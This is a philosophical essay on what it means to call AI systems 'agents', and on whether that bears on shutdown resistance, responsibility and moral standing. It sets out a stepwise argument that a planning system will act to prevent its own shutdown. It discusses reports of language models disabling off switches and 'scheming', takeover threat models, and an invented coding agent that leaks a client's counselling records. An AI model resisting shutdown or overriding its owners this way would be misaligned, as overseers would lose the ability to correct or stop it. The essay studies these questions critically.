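Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which first appeared in 2021, openly states its assumptions about agents. It concerns systems with three properties. They are very capable at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, business or hacking. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Those models represent fairly accurately what the systems could achieve by gaining and keeping power. None of these properties requires the systems to feel anything.

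In this spirit, the argument about the switch can do without the words "agent" and "want" altogether:

1. The system models the results of its options and chooses by them.
2. It ranks some future outcomes above others.
3. Its model shows that a shutdown would make the higher-ranked outcomes less likely, and that it could prevent the shutdown.
4. Nothing else in its ranking outweighs this.
5. So it will act to prevent the shutdown.

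This is the best reply to the charge of equivocation, because every word keeps the same meaning throughout. A critic who says that machines don't really want things has not denied any of the premises. The premises may still be false of a particular system, but we need evidence to find out.

The first premise needs evidence that the system's predictions help to cause its choices. Finding the predictions inside the system isn't enough, because the experiments on rhyming couplets showed that a model can contain information and make little use of it. The second premise needs a goal that lasts long enough for a shutdown to threaten it, since an agent that ranks outcomes only until its current task ends has no reason to care what happens afterwards. Tests of goal drift give mixed evidence about whether goals last that long.

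The third premise can fail even for a clever planner. Suppose Nadia's booking agent learns that its server will restart at noon. If its notes will survive, the agent can leave a message about the half-finished booking and let the restart happen. Researchers could test why a system resists shutdown by varying how much the shutdown would set back its task. A system that interferes with shutdown only when nobody else will finish the task is probably protecting the task. But if it also interferes when a replacement is ready to finish it, the task doesn't explain its behaviour.

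Designers can probably do the most about the fourth premise. A system might rank its owner's instructions above finishing the job, as the taxi driver does. Whether training can make this ranking reliable is a hard question, and giving the system no feelings about survival would not answer it.

### Planning without a goal of one's own

In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas questioned the assumption that all the ingredients of agency come together. They list four: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to carry plans out. An adult human usually has all four, but people also divide them up. When a patient is in a coma, the goals come from the patient's wishes and a doctor supplies the other three. A career coach makes plans for someone else's ambitions. Google Maps can plan a route to the hospital without having the goal of getting there.

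Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that developers could build AI systems with strong abilities and no goals of their own. Such a planner would take a goal and a description of the situation, and return a plan. It could explain how a robot might avoid being switched off without having any goal of its own that the answer would serve, much as a locksmith can explain how to break into a house without planning to do it.

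They acknowledge that it may be hard to build a strong general-purpose planner that doesn't develop some goal of its own, in which case its plans might serve that goal as well as the user's. Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to separate planning ability from wanting to fail, because they think that abilities and wantlike behaviour will tend to grow together. Google Maps doesn't settle whether the two can be separated, because it plans within a map that people have supplied, whereas a system that could plan anything would have to learn about the world for itself.

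The separation can also break down once the planner is deployed. If a company combines it with a fixed goal, lets it run commands and calls it again after every step, the combined system may meet all the premises of the argument, even though no part does so alone. Anyone assessing the risk then has to look at the whole system, including what its owner has told it to do when somebody wants to switch it off.

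### Should researchers say that a model "wants" to survive?

Researchers have reported that some language models act to prevent their own shutdown. Descriptions of such findings often use words like "scheming", "deceiving" and "wanting".

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to credit the animals with human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory to test. The best-known case is a chimpanzee called Nim, whose signing impressed his teachers. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim, he found that Nim had often copied signs a teacher had just made. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks the same mistakes, and that researchers often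 describe AI models in mental terms that go beyond what their experiments support.

Their criticism is strongest where a single word contains several claims. Saying that a model "schemed" implies that it had a goal of its own, made a plan and hid the plan. A transcript in which the model disables a switch might show none of these. A commenter on Human Progress interprets such results as role-play, arguing that the same models resist shutdown or comply depending on how the set-up is worded. This is only a blog comment, but researchers can test whether changing the wording changes the behaviour. Others distinguish between a model that blocks a shutdown because it has just been told to finish a task and one that would try to avoid shutdown regardless of its task. The first is evidence of the second only if the behaviour carries over to other tasks.

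One reply, from Dennett's intentional stance, is that the phrase "it is trying to stay on" is useful if it correctly predicts that a model will look for a second method when the first fails. Another is that mechanical language can also mislead. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mistake "mechanomorphism", giving the example of someone who expects an AI to be rigid and thoughtless because it is a machine. A reader who learns only that a program "produced an unexpected output" may not realise that it got past three safeguards.

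Both replies defend using mental words when they help with prediction, so they don't justify using them before anyone has tested the predictions. Summerfield and colleagues don't need to ban the words either. A report could first state how often a model interfered with the switch, whether it tried again after failing, and whether it still interfered when another copy was ready to finish the job. If the report then described the model as "wanting" to stay on, readers would know what the word meant.

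## Is an AI system safe if it has no real intentions?

Some critics think the argument about off switches fails at the start because machines don't really want anything, and so won't set out to hurt anybody. The philosopher John Searle argued this in 2014. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also tell people not to fear AI, because they think no computer could match human intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue instead that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. Pinker does think machines can have purposes, which Searle denied.

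### Searle's argument

In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The passage appears in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Searle argued that people design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, but nothing psychological goes on inside them. In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing chess or of anything else.

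His argument can be set out like this:

1. Computers are not conscious.
2. Nothing has real beliefs, desires or motives without consciousness.
3. Nothing can intentionally set out to destroy people without real beliefs, desires and motives.
4. So no computer will intentionally set out to destroy people.
5. So there is no real danger that computers will kill people by themselves.

The first four lines use the thick sense of "agent", and line 4 follows if the premises are true. Line 5 needs the thin sense, because computers kill people "by themselves", in the sense that should worry anyone, if they do it without a person telling them to. To get from line 4 to line 5, Searle has to assume that only something that intends to kill people could kill them in this way. Critics find the reverse slip in arguments for AI risk, which may start with the thin sense of "agent" and end with the thick one.

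A defender could say that Searle meant only to rule out malice. He accepted that behaviour is all that matters "for many purposes", such as flying a plane, and said that consciousness matters if the worry is about a malicious superintelligence. On that reading the argument stops at line 4 and may well be sound. But Bostrom hadn't predicted malice. He takes no position in his book on whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and in a footnote he calls "true intentionality" irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI points out that Searle never mentions these passages.

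Searle also compared a computer model of a heart with an artificial heart, which really pumps blood. He thought a real artificial mind would likewise have to duplicate what brains do. Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, asks in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in terror. It can't, but it still keeps the patient alive by pumping blood. Similarly, how dangerous a machine is depends on whether it can choose actions that work, and a machine that can do this may lack everything else that Searle associated with a mind.

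Another of Searle's distinctions helps his critics. He held that mountains exist whatever people think, but that money and the "computation" machines perform depend on people's attitudes. Like a mountain, a plane's descent doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, even if a current in its autopilot counts as a calculation only because somebody interprets it that way.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in a passage quoted in an online discussion, Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022). Chalmers proposed measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, and said that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

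### The missile and the bottle factory

The best-known reply uses the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is most simply explained, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, by saying that it has the goal of hitting its target. Someone it was chasing would hardly say, "I'm not worried, because machines can't have goals!" MIRI offers a version with Deep Blue, in which a robotic knight may crush a person trapped on a giant chessboard. That person would care how good the computer was at achieving its aims, and would hardly care whether it was literally playing chess.

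The missile is a weak reply to Searle because people built and fired it to destroy something. Searle accepted that people could use machines this way, and he found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer making robots that kill every human they see. He denied that machines would do this without a person who intended it, so a counterexample has to be a disaster that nobody intended.

MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a firm whose faulty trading software made millions of automated decisions in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost it $440 million. Nobody at the firm wanted this to happen, and the software had no motive.

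The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had warned about such failures half a century earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell before he realised he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines with the magic in old stories, which does exactly what people ask. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener wrote that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started, they need to check beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

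Wiener worried about machines' speed and their ability to learn. A machine may act so fast that it does damage before people understand what it is doing. He also rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it, citing a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

Stuart Russell later gave a more mathematical version. In a reply quoted by MIRI, he said the primary concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions" and not "spooky emergent consciousness". A system whose objective depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extremes.

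Wiener's factory can be adapted to show this. Suppose a program chooses the speed of the machines, *s*, and the amount of cooling water they take from a river, *w*. Each can be anything from 0 to 10. The program's score is the number of bottles it makes:

score = 100*s* + *w*

A town downstream gets whatever water is left, which is 10 − *w*. The program gets its best score, 1,010, by setting both numbers to 10, and the town gets nothing. Leaving the town all its water would have cost only 10 bottles, but the town isn't in the formula. Suppose the owner now adds 2 points for each unit of water left in the river:

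score = 100*s* + *w* + 2(10 − *w*) = 100*s* + 20 − *w*

After the change, the program does best by taking no water at all, although it still has no feelings about the town.

This shows how a system without intentions can cause harm, but the factory program wouldn't defend itself if the owner tried to switch it off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argued in 2019 that a superintelligent system would defend itself, though only to achieve its objective and not because it "wants to stay alive". He thought people couldn't just switch it off, any more than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. Neither the missile nor the factory program can model an off switch, so neither example shows that a machine would resist.

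### Landgrebe and Smith on the limits of computers

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument of their first edition, from 2022. They argue that a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds a human's is impossible, because human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, a complex dynamic system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that runs on a computer. Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, said that getting past this barrier would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus, and that they did not expect one soon (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022).

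If Landgrebe and Smith's argument works for human intelligence, it should work for the human will, which also depends on the brain. Searle would have denied that a computer had real motives even if it behaved exactly like a person. Landgrebe and Smith instead say that no computer will ever perform that well, so one that did would prove them wrong.

A common reply, made by the Future of Life Institute, is that brains are made of ordinary matter and that no law of physics prevents a more intelligent arrangement of it. This doesn't quite answer Landgrebe and Smith, because their claim is about computers.

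A stronger objection is that engineers don't need to model a brain to match what it does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any model of his nervous system, and programs now outperform people at a growing range of intellectual work, also without modeling the brain. To reach their conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that copying the brain is the only way to reproduce its abilities.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that no machine will ever equal a human mind. Even if that were true, it wouldn't justify the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Knight Capital's software could only trade, and it still lost $440 million in one morning.

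### The drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself. Animals evolved a survival instinct through natural selection. AI systems didn't evolve, so they have no such instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador conclude that even a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world, so their argument doesn't depend on machines lacking minds.

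They support it with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Since both sexes belong to the same intelligent species, intelligence can't be what makes the males fight.

Pinker had made much the same case in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes in an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* explains purpose as control guided by the difference between how things are and a goal state. By that definition, homing missiles and thermostats have purposes. Pinker therefore can't use Searle's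 premise that machines have no motives, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't produce a lust for power, but they can do a lot of damage without one. An elephant can ruin a farmer's maize just by walking through it. Russell's reply to Pinker and LeCun is Bostrom's argument that a machine may protect itself or seek resources as a means to some other goal.

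Russell puts this carelessly when he says that the machine will have "those emotions anyway, as subgoals", because a subgoal isn't an emotion. Someone who is afraid of heights may stay afraid even behind thick glass, whereas a planner drops a subgoal as soon as it stops being useful. So Pinker's claim that machines needn't have any urge for power is compatible with Russell's claim that they might take it anyway.

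LeCun and Zador say that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but they would remain under human command. Wiener had already explained why command might not be enough. He thought learning machines might one day control nuclear weapons. Real nuclear wars are too rare to learn from, so these machines would have to train on war games. If the rules of the game didn't match what the country really wanted, a machine might obey its instructions throughout and still win on points at the cost of "national survival".

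Pinker finds this kind of story self-refuting. It assumes that engineers who could build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. It also assumes that an AI able to rewire brains would be stupid enough to flood a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He considers working out what people mean and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence.

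Pinker is right that a capable system needn't take instructions literally. A language model asked to "grab the waiter", one of his examples, will understand that nobody wants the waiter seized. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it, as a con man does with his victim. Russell makes this point in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert society without seeing the problems it was causing. Russell says the machine may see the problems and disregard them if its objective leaves them out. Pinker's own slogan, that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, also counts against him, because it implies that being smart isn't the same as wanting what people want.

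Pinker also based part of his reassurance on the AI of the time, which he described in *Tech Prophecy* as confined to problems that needed no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". That description does not fit current agents that break a task into steps and carry them out.

Pinker (2026) continued the argument in September with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, a reply to the blogger, who had challenged him to a debate. It appeared under a line that said the dangers of AI are real. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". In November, Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Four days later, he was the guest on *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast that discussed whether greater intelligence comes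 with a desire for power.

### Two ways to have no intentions

Saying that a machine has no intentions might mean that it experiences and understands nothing. It might also mean that the machine has no stable plans, no goals beyond its current task, and no tendency to persist when circumstances change. The second claim is about what intentions do, and it is much more relevant to safety.

Suppose a housing association asks a program that controls the heating in a block of flats to cut the gas bill by a fifth before the end of March. Mr Osei, who is 84 and at home all day, uses more gas than any other resident, so the program turns his heating down to 14°C.

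Suppose the caretaker then learns for certain that the program feels nothing. This gives him no reason to expect Mr Osei's flat to get warmer, since the program still has its target and controls the valve. MIRI similarly points out that hikers can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, though the answer might affect how they ought to treat it.

A lack of understanding could matter indirectly by making the program worse at its job. If it didn't understand what cold does to people, it might not foresee that Mr Osei would complain or that the association would overrule it. MIRI likewise allows that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. In that case, unconscious machines would be safer, but only because they planned badly, which anyone could see by watching them plan.

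Now suppose instead that the program lacks lasting plans and aims. The caretaker can predict a good deal from this, and he can check it:

| What the program supposedly lacks | What the caretaker can try | Result if it does lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Locking Mr Osei's valve open | It reports an error and leaves the flat warm |
| Stable plans | Giving it a day of other work | It doesn't return to its plan for the flats |
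| Goals beyond the task | Cancelling the target | It stops trying to save gas |

A program that persisted might respond to the locked valve by lowering the hot-water temperature for the whole building. Language-model agents often do look for another route, as Nadia's did when her train sold out, so the critic can't count on the result in the first row. The last row matters most for the fear of a takeover, because a program that stops acting on gas use when somebody cancels the target won't spend the summer getting control of other buildings.

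Brooks may have had something like this second reading in mind in 2014, when he wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and that robots using it would be useful tools. If he meant an ability to plan, his forecast was at least testable, but it has turned out too low, since AI systems can already plan tasks that lizards can't, such as booking train tickets.

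A testable claim covers less. Searle's argument was about computers in general, and Landgrebe and Smith say "never", but the caretaker's results hold only for one program in one building, and its maker might add a better memory next month. Other software can also supply the persistence that the program lacks. If a scheduler restarts it every morning with the same target, Mr Osei will wake up cold each day even though the program never remembers him.

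Nor does the absence of lasting plans prevent harm within a single task. Knight Capital's software needed only forty-five minutes.

### Is the greater danger in how people treat machines?

O'Gorman wasn't reassured by Searle, though he wasn't especially worried about superintelligence. In The Hedgehog Review he argued that there was already a greater danger, because people behave as though computers believe and desire things, and "ascribe them human agency". Facal reports that Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre warned at the 2026 Montreal symposium that the word "agent" may encourage this and confuse people about whom to trust.

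Alexis Morin-Martel, another speaker there, described the opposite mistake. He drew on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between the participant stance, which treats somebody as a person who can explain, apologise and answer for what they do, and the objective stance, which treats them as a thing to manage. Morin-Martel expects that as it gets harder to tell people from chatbots, people will develop "agentic distrust", a habit of suspecting that whoever is writing isn't a genuine agent. They may then take the objective stance towards real people.

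These dangers compete with AI takeover for attention. LeCun and Zador complain that talk of a takeover distracts people from more likely harms, such as autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Talk of scheming machines may also strengthen the habit that O'Gorman dislikes. But the dangers compete only for attention, since people's mistakes about machines don't make the machines safer.

In the block of flats, the dangers can combine even if the program has no intentions. Suppose the caretaker comes to think of the program as a conscientious colleague. He gives it the code to the plant room and stops checking the temperatures. Mr Osei emails the office to complain, but the staff, who get a lot of automated messages, mistake his for one of them and delete it.

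The same could be true on a larger scale. Pinker argues that even an AI bent on power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. People who trust a program as they would a colleague are likely to give it passwords and money, and to give it the benefit of the doubt. If Pinker is right that a takeover would need human help, the trust O'Gorman warns about would make that help easier to get.

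O'Gorman's claim that the danger he describes is the *greater* one is harder to assess. It was certainly the more immediate one in 2014. Which is greater now depends on what AI systems can do and how much control people give them, and no definition of "agent" can settle that. Reminding the caretaker that the program has no feelings wouldn't be enough either, because he might decide it is a tool rather than a colleague and still not check Mr Osei's flat.

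## Does being an agent bring responsibility or moral standing?

When a program does harm that nobody intended, somebody may still be accountable for it. Suppose a counselling service asks a freelance developer, Marta, to add online booking to its website, and she gives the job to a coding agent, a language-model agent that writes software. To help with testing, the agent makes the website copy every booking, including the client's name and reason for coming, into a log file. It leaves the file where anyone can open it. Marta skims the finished change, which is 3,000 lines long, and approves it. Two months later, the employer of one client, Tom, finds the file and learns that Tom is getting help for a drinking problem.

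The story is invented, but coding agents do make choices like this. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that an agent adding a feature also decides whether to write personal data to logs. By the time a developer approves the work, "nobody may have made these choices deliberately".

Being an agent in the thin sense does not make the coding agent responsible for the leak, even though it created the log. That is the only sense in which it is uncontroversially an agent. A thermostat is an agent in the same sense, and nobody holds it responsible when a pipe freezes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts hold people responsible only if they had some control over what happened, could have foreseen the consequences, and acted freely. An agent in the thin sense need not be able to foresee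 consequences or act freely.

The people involved don't clearly meet these conditions either. Marta didn't know about the file, the company that makes the agent has never heard of Tom, and the counselling service can't read code. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a growing "responsibility gap", in which machines become so hard to predict and control that blaming any human for what the machines do seems unfair.

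### Accountable but not responsible

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed treating some software as a moral agent without treating it as responsible. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) say that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. At the chosen level, an agent must have:

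- **Interactivity:** it responds to its environment by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

This is stricter than the thin sense. An ordinary thermostat is not autonomous, because it changes state only in response to a reading. The coding agent seems to meet all three conditions. It reads and edits files, and it moves from one step to the next without new instructions. After several failed tests, it might save a note to log everything and then follow it on later jobs.

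Whether a system counts as adaptable depends on what the observer can see. Floridi's book *The Ethics of Information* gives the example of Menace, a machine from 1961 that learns noughts and crosses. Menace has a matchbox for each of 304 positions, and it picks a move by drawing a coloured bead at random from the matching box. It loses the beads it drew after a defeat and gains more of them after a draw or a win. Someone who only watches a series of games sees its play change, so Menace is an agent at that level. It isn't an agent at the level of someone who can look inside the boxes, because that person sees one fixed rule for adding and removing beads.

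The coding agent's notes are like the beads, so it could stop being an agent as soon as an investigator opened them. Floridi says that observers choose a level for a reason, which they must justify, and that most users can't see a program's code anyway. But an investigator who wants to know what happened to Tom's data has a good reason to read the notes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the related objection that, at the designer's level, a program working from a table it can't modify is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for it.

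For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a *moral* agent if it can do good or evil, whether or not it has a mind. It is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a good deed while thinking it is playing a game. On this view, the coding agent is accountable for the leak but not responsible for it, and the appropriate response is to modify, disconnect or delete it. Floridi says this no more punishes the agent than building higher banks punishes a river. He adds that the engineers remain responsible for their designs.

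This approach lets people fix the software before they agree on whom to blame. Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" to avoid equivocating on "responsible", but the new word invites the same mistake, because it usually means having to answer to somebody. The coding agent can write Tom an apology, but it has no money to compensate him with and no reputation to lose. If the counselling service tells Tom that the agent is accountable, he may well conclude that nobody else is.

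### Johnson's reply

In *Computer systems*, Deborah Johnson (2006) argues that computers are part of the moral world but are not moral agents. She lists five conditions an action must meet for people to judge it morally. A computer can meet four of them: something outward happens, an internal state causes it, it has an effect, and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. The remaining condition is that the internal state must be mental and include an "intending to act". Johnson imagines two men who have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something terrible, but only one forms the intention to stop her and picks up a gun. Johnson locates human freedom in the forming of that intention, and she argues that computers have nothing like it.

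Computer programs and other artifacts carry the intentions of the people who make and use them. Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill that child, but the designer built the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. She applies the same reasoning to a program that learns by itself how to break into computers. If its designer and user can't foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's safety, and their ignorance doesn't excuse them.

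On Johnson's view, Tom should hold responsible both the company that built the coding agent and Marta, who used it on confidential records and barely read the result. It is harder to decide how much blame Marta deserves. Facal reports that participants at the Montreal symposium doubted that formal human oversight is enough when a system usually works well and people gradually learn to defer to it. The company may have encouraged that habit.

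Johnson's strongest conclusion, that computers can never be moral agents, goes beyond her argument. She says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability is like human freedom, which supports only the claim that we can't tell whether computers can be moral agents. But the case against Marta doesn't depend on ruling that out. If she had hired a human subcontractor who left the file open, he would have been responsible, and she might still have owed Tom an apology for not checking.

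### Companies and machines

Christian List compares AI systems with companies, which are also non-human and also pursue goals. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends the view that some organised groups are moral agents and can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. His work with Philip Pettit shows how a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose the company that makes the coding agent will warn its customers about leaks only if the problem is serious and a warning would help. Its three directors disagree:

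| | Is it serious? | Would a warning help? | Send a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the directors vote on the first two questions and follow the results, the company sends a warning even though two of the three directors oppose sending it. The company's decision is therefore hard to explain just by adding up what its directors wanted. The company might be responsible for Tom's leak even if no single employee did anything very wrong.

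List (2021) tentatively argues that AI systems could also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. *Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) requires a responsible agent to face a morally significant choice, be able to judge what is at stake, and have control over which option it takes. The coding agent's choice was morally significant because it affected people's privacy. If Marta had asked whether to publish her clients' names, the agent would probably have said no, so it may be able to judge what is at stake. But it still left the file open. A careless person in the same position would be to blame, because he could have acted on what he knew. To show that the coding agent could have done so too, researchers would need to test whether its judgements about privacy reliably affect the software it writes.

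Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, rejects the argument that machines can be morally responsible because companies can, on the grounds that designers determine the beliefs and desires behind a machine's choices. That is too simple for a language model, since nobody at the company decided that the model should log clients' names. A better reason for treating companies and machines differently is that a company contains people who can understand what they did to Tom and change how the company works.

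List doesn't want victims to have to wait for philosophers to settle this question. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers design it to be moral or somebody agrees beforehand to accept liability. With such an agreement, Tom would know whom to ask for compensation. The reply objects that requiring "moral" AI demands too much, and that an agreement can fill the responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the party accepting liability responsible. The second objection is right about blame but less convincing about compensation, since an insurer can pay for storm damage without having done anything wrong.

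### Could a simple learning program matter morally?

Tom has moral standing, meaning that what happens to him matters for his own sake. Deleting the coding agent might inconvenience Marta, but whether it could wrong the agent is a separate question. Whether the agent is responsible for its actions doesn't settle this, since a baby has moral standing and isn't responsible for anything.

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Brian Tomasik argued in 2014 that even the reinforcement-learning programs of the time mattered very slightly:

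1. Sentience, and with it moral importance, comes in degrees that depend on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
3. Those operations are relevant to wellbeing.
4. So these programs deserve a very small amount of moral consideration.

The brain's dopamine system, for example, appears to learn from errors in predicted reward, much as some of these programs do. Tomasik adds that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still give some probability to these programs being conscious.

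Tomasik calls the programs "agents", but his argument would be no weaker if he called them "programs" throughout. In his argument, a thermostat doesn't gain moral standing just by sensing and acting, and a program gains little by imitating a single feature of a mind. For example, he describes a program that checks a stored word labelled "mood" and prints "smile" or "cry", and he doesn't consider it appreciably conscious.

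The first step is the most doubtful, because something can come in degrees and still be completely absent. Coffee can be more or less sweet, but black coffee without sugar isn't slightly sweet. Tomasik thinks that "conscious", like "table", is partly a label that people decide how to apply. If so, calling a program barely sentient may reflect how he uses the word as much as what the program is like.

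It is also hard to interpret rewards as pleasure and pain. Suppose a robot can finish a ten-step task by a route that earns −1 at each step or by one that earns −3. The totals are −10 and −30, so the first route is better. If the robot's designer adds 5 to every reward, every penalty becomes a positive reward and the totals become 40 and 20. The first route is still better by the same amount, so the robot has the same reason to choose it. A negative number therefore can't be enough for suffering by itself, and anyone who thinks the robot suffers has to point to something else in how it works.

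### Robust agency

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, describes two routes to moral standing for AI, one through consciousness and the other through "robust agency", which requires much more than sensing and acting. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agency that might be enough. Intentional and rational agency largely match the levels of the same names that Sebo described in Montreal, except that rational agency here also includes adopting principles about what to believe and do. Reflective agency, which comes between them, adds to intentional agency the capacity to consider one's own beliefs, desires and intentions and to endorse or reject them.

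They argue that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough for moral standing, and a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have it. They don't claim that all three do give a being moral standing, or that any current system has them. They conclude that companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies. The thermostat and the mood program lack even intentional agency. Whether the coding agent has it depends on the unresolved dispute about whether language models have intentions.

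The usual objection is that agency without feeling is not enough for moral standing. If Marta stops the coding agent halfway through a job, its goal goes unmet, but if the agent feels nothing and never has, it is hard to see how this is bad for it. Companies seem to support the objection. List thinks they can be agents, but few people think that closing a company wrongs the company itself, as opposed to its staff and customers. List would consider a stronger moral status for AI systems only if they became conscious.

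One reply is that people can be harmed without feeling it. A man whose friends mock him behind his back may never find out, but many philosophers think his life goes worse, because he wanted real friends and doesn't have them. If unmet desires can be bad in themselves, perhaps they are bad for an unfeeling agent too. David Chalmers makes a related point with imaginary "Vulcans", who are conscious and have plans but feel no pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be wrong to kill one for a trivial reason.

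These examples show that someone can be harmed without feeling hurt. But the man and the Vulcans are both conscious, so neither example shows that something that has never had any experience can be harmed. I therefore think robust agency is a weaker basis for moral standing than consciousness. It can still justify modest precautions, because Long, Sebo and colleagues require only a realistic possibility of moral standing, and nobody has shown that moral standing requires experience.

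### Does "agentic" prevent the slide?

Researchers in applied fields have noticed that "agent" suggests too much, and some now prefer "agentic". In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) explain that the adjective became popular partly because "agent" was ambiguous. They use "agenticness" for a spectrum and drop the requirement of mental states. Their four conditions are Floridi and Sanders's three plus "normativity", which they take from Barandiaran and colleagues. Barandiaran and colleagues meant a norm of the system's own, but Wissuchek and Zschech accept goals that users supply. They conclude that AI based on large models arguably shows "the highest level of agency observed to date". A reader who remembers the original condition could easily take this to mean that such systems have their own goals.

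Ranisch and Salloch (2026) also shift between two definitions of agency in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. They recommend "agentic" as the more flexible word and begin with the standard definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally. Two sentences later, citing Russell and Norvig, they define being an agent as perceiving and acting on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. "Autonomy" is a further problem because they use it in two senses. They warn that an AI system's high degree of autonomy, in the engineering sense, might lead it to act against a patient's autonomy, in the moral sense.

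Cheong and colleagues separate the two meanings more clearly. They treat "agentic AI" as a technical term for systems that pursue goals and use tools, and say that "agency" means something different in philosophy. They also review 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents. One passage they quote still infers autonomy from agency. It starts with questions about blame and ends with the claim that if AI systems are agents, "it presupposes they have or could have autonomy".

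The word "agentic" makes it easier to talk about degrees, but it doesn't prevent the slide, because it still means something like "having agency" and readers still have to ask which kind. Writers avoid the problem more reliably when they name the capacity that matters, such as using tools unattended or revising one's own desires. The practical advice from Cheong and colleagues needs neither word. They tell teams to decide which choices the software must refer to a human, to keep its changes small enough to review, and to record who approved what. If Marta had done this, she would probably have spotted the log before Tom's employer did.
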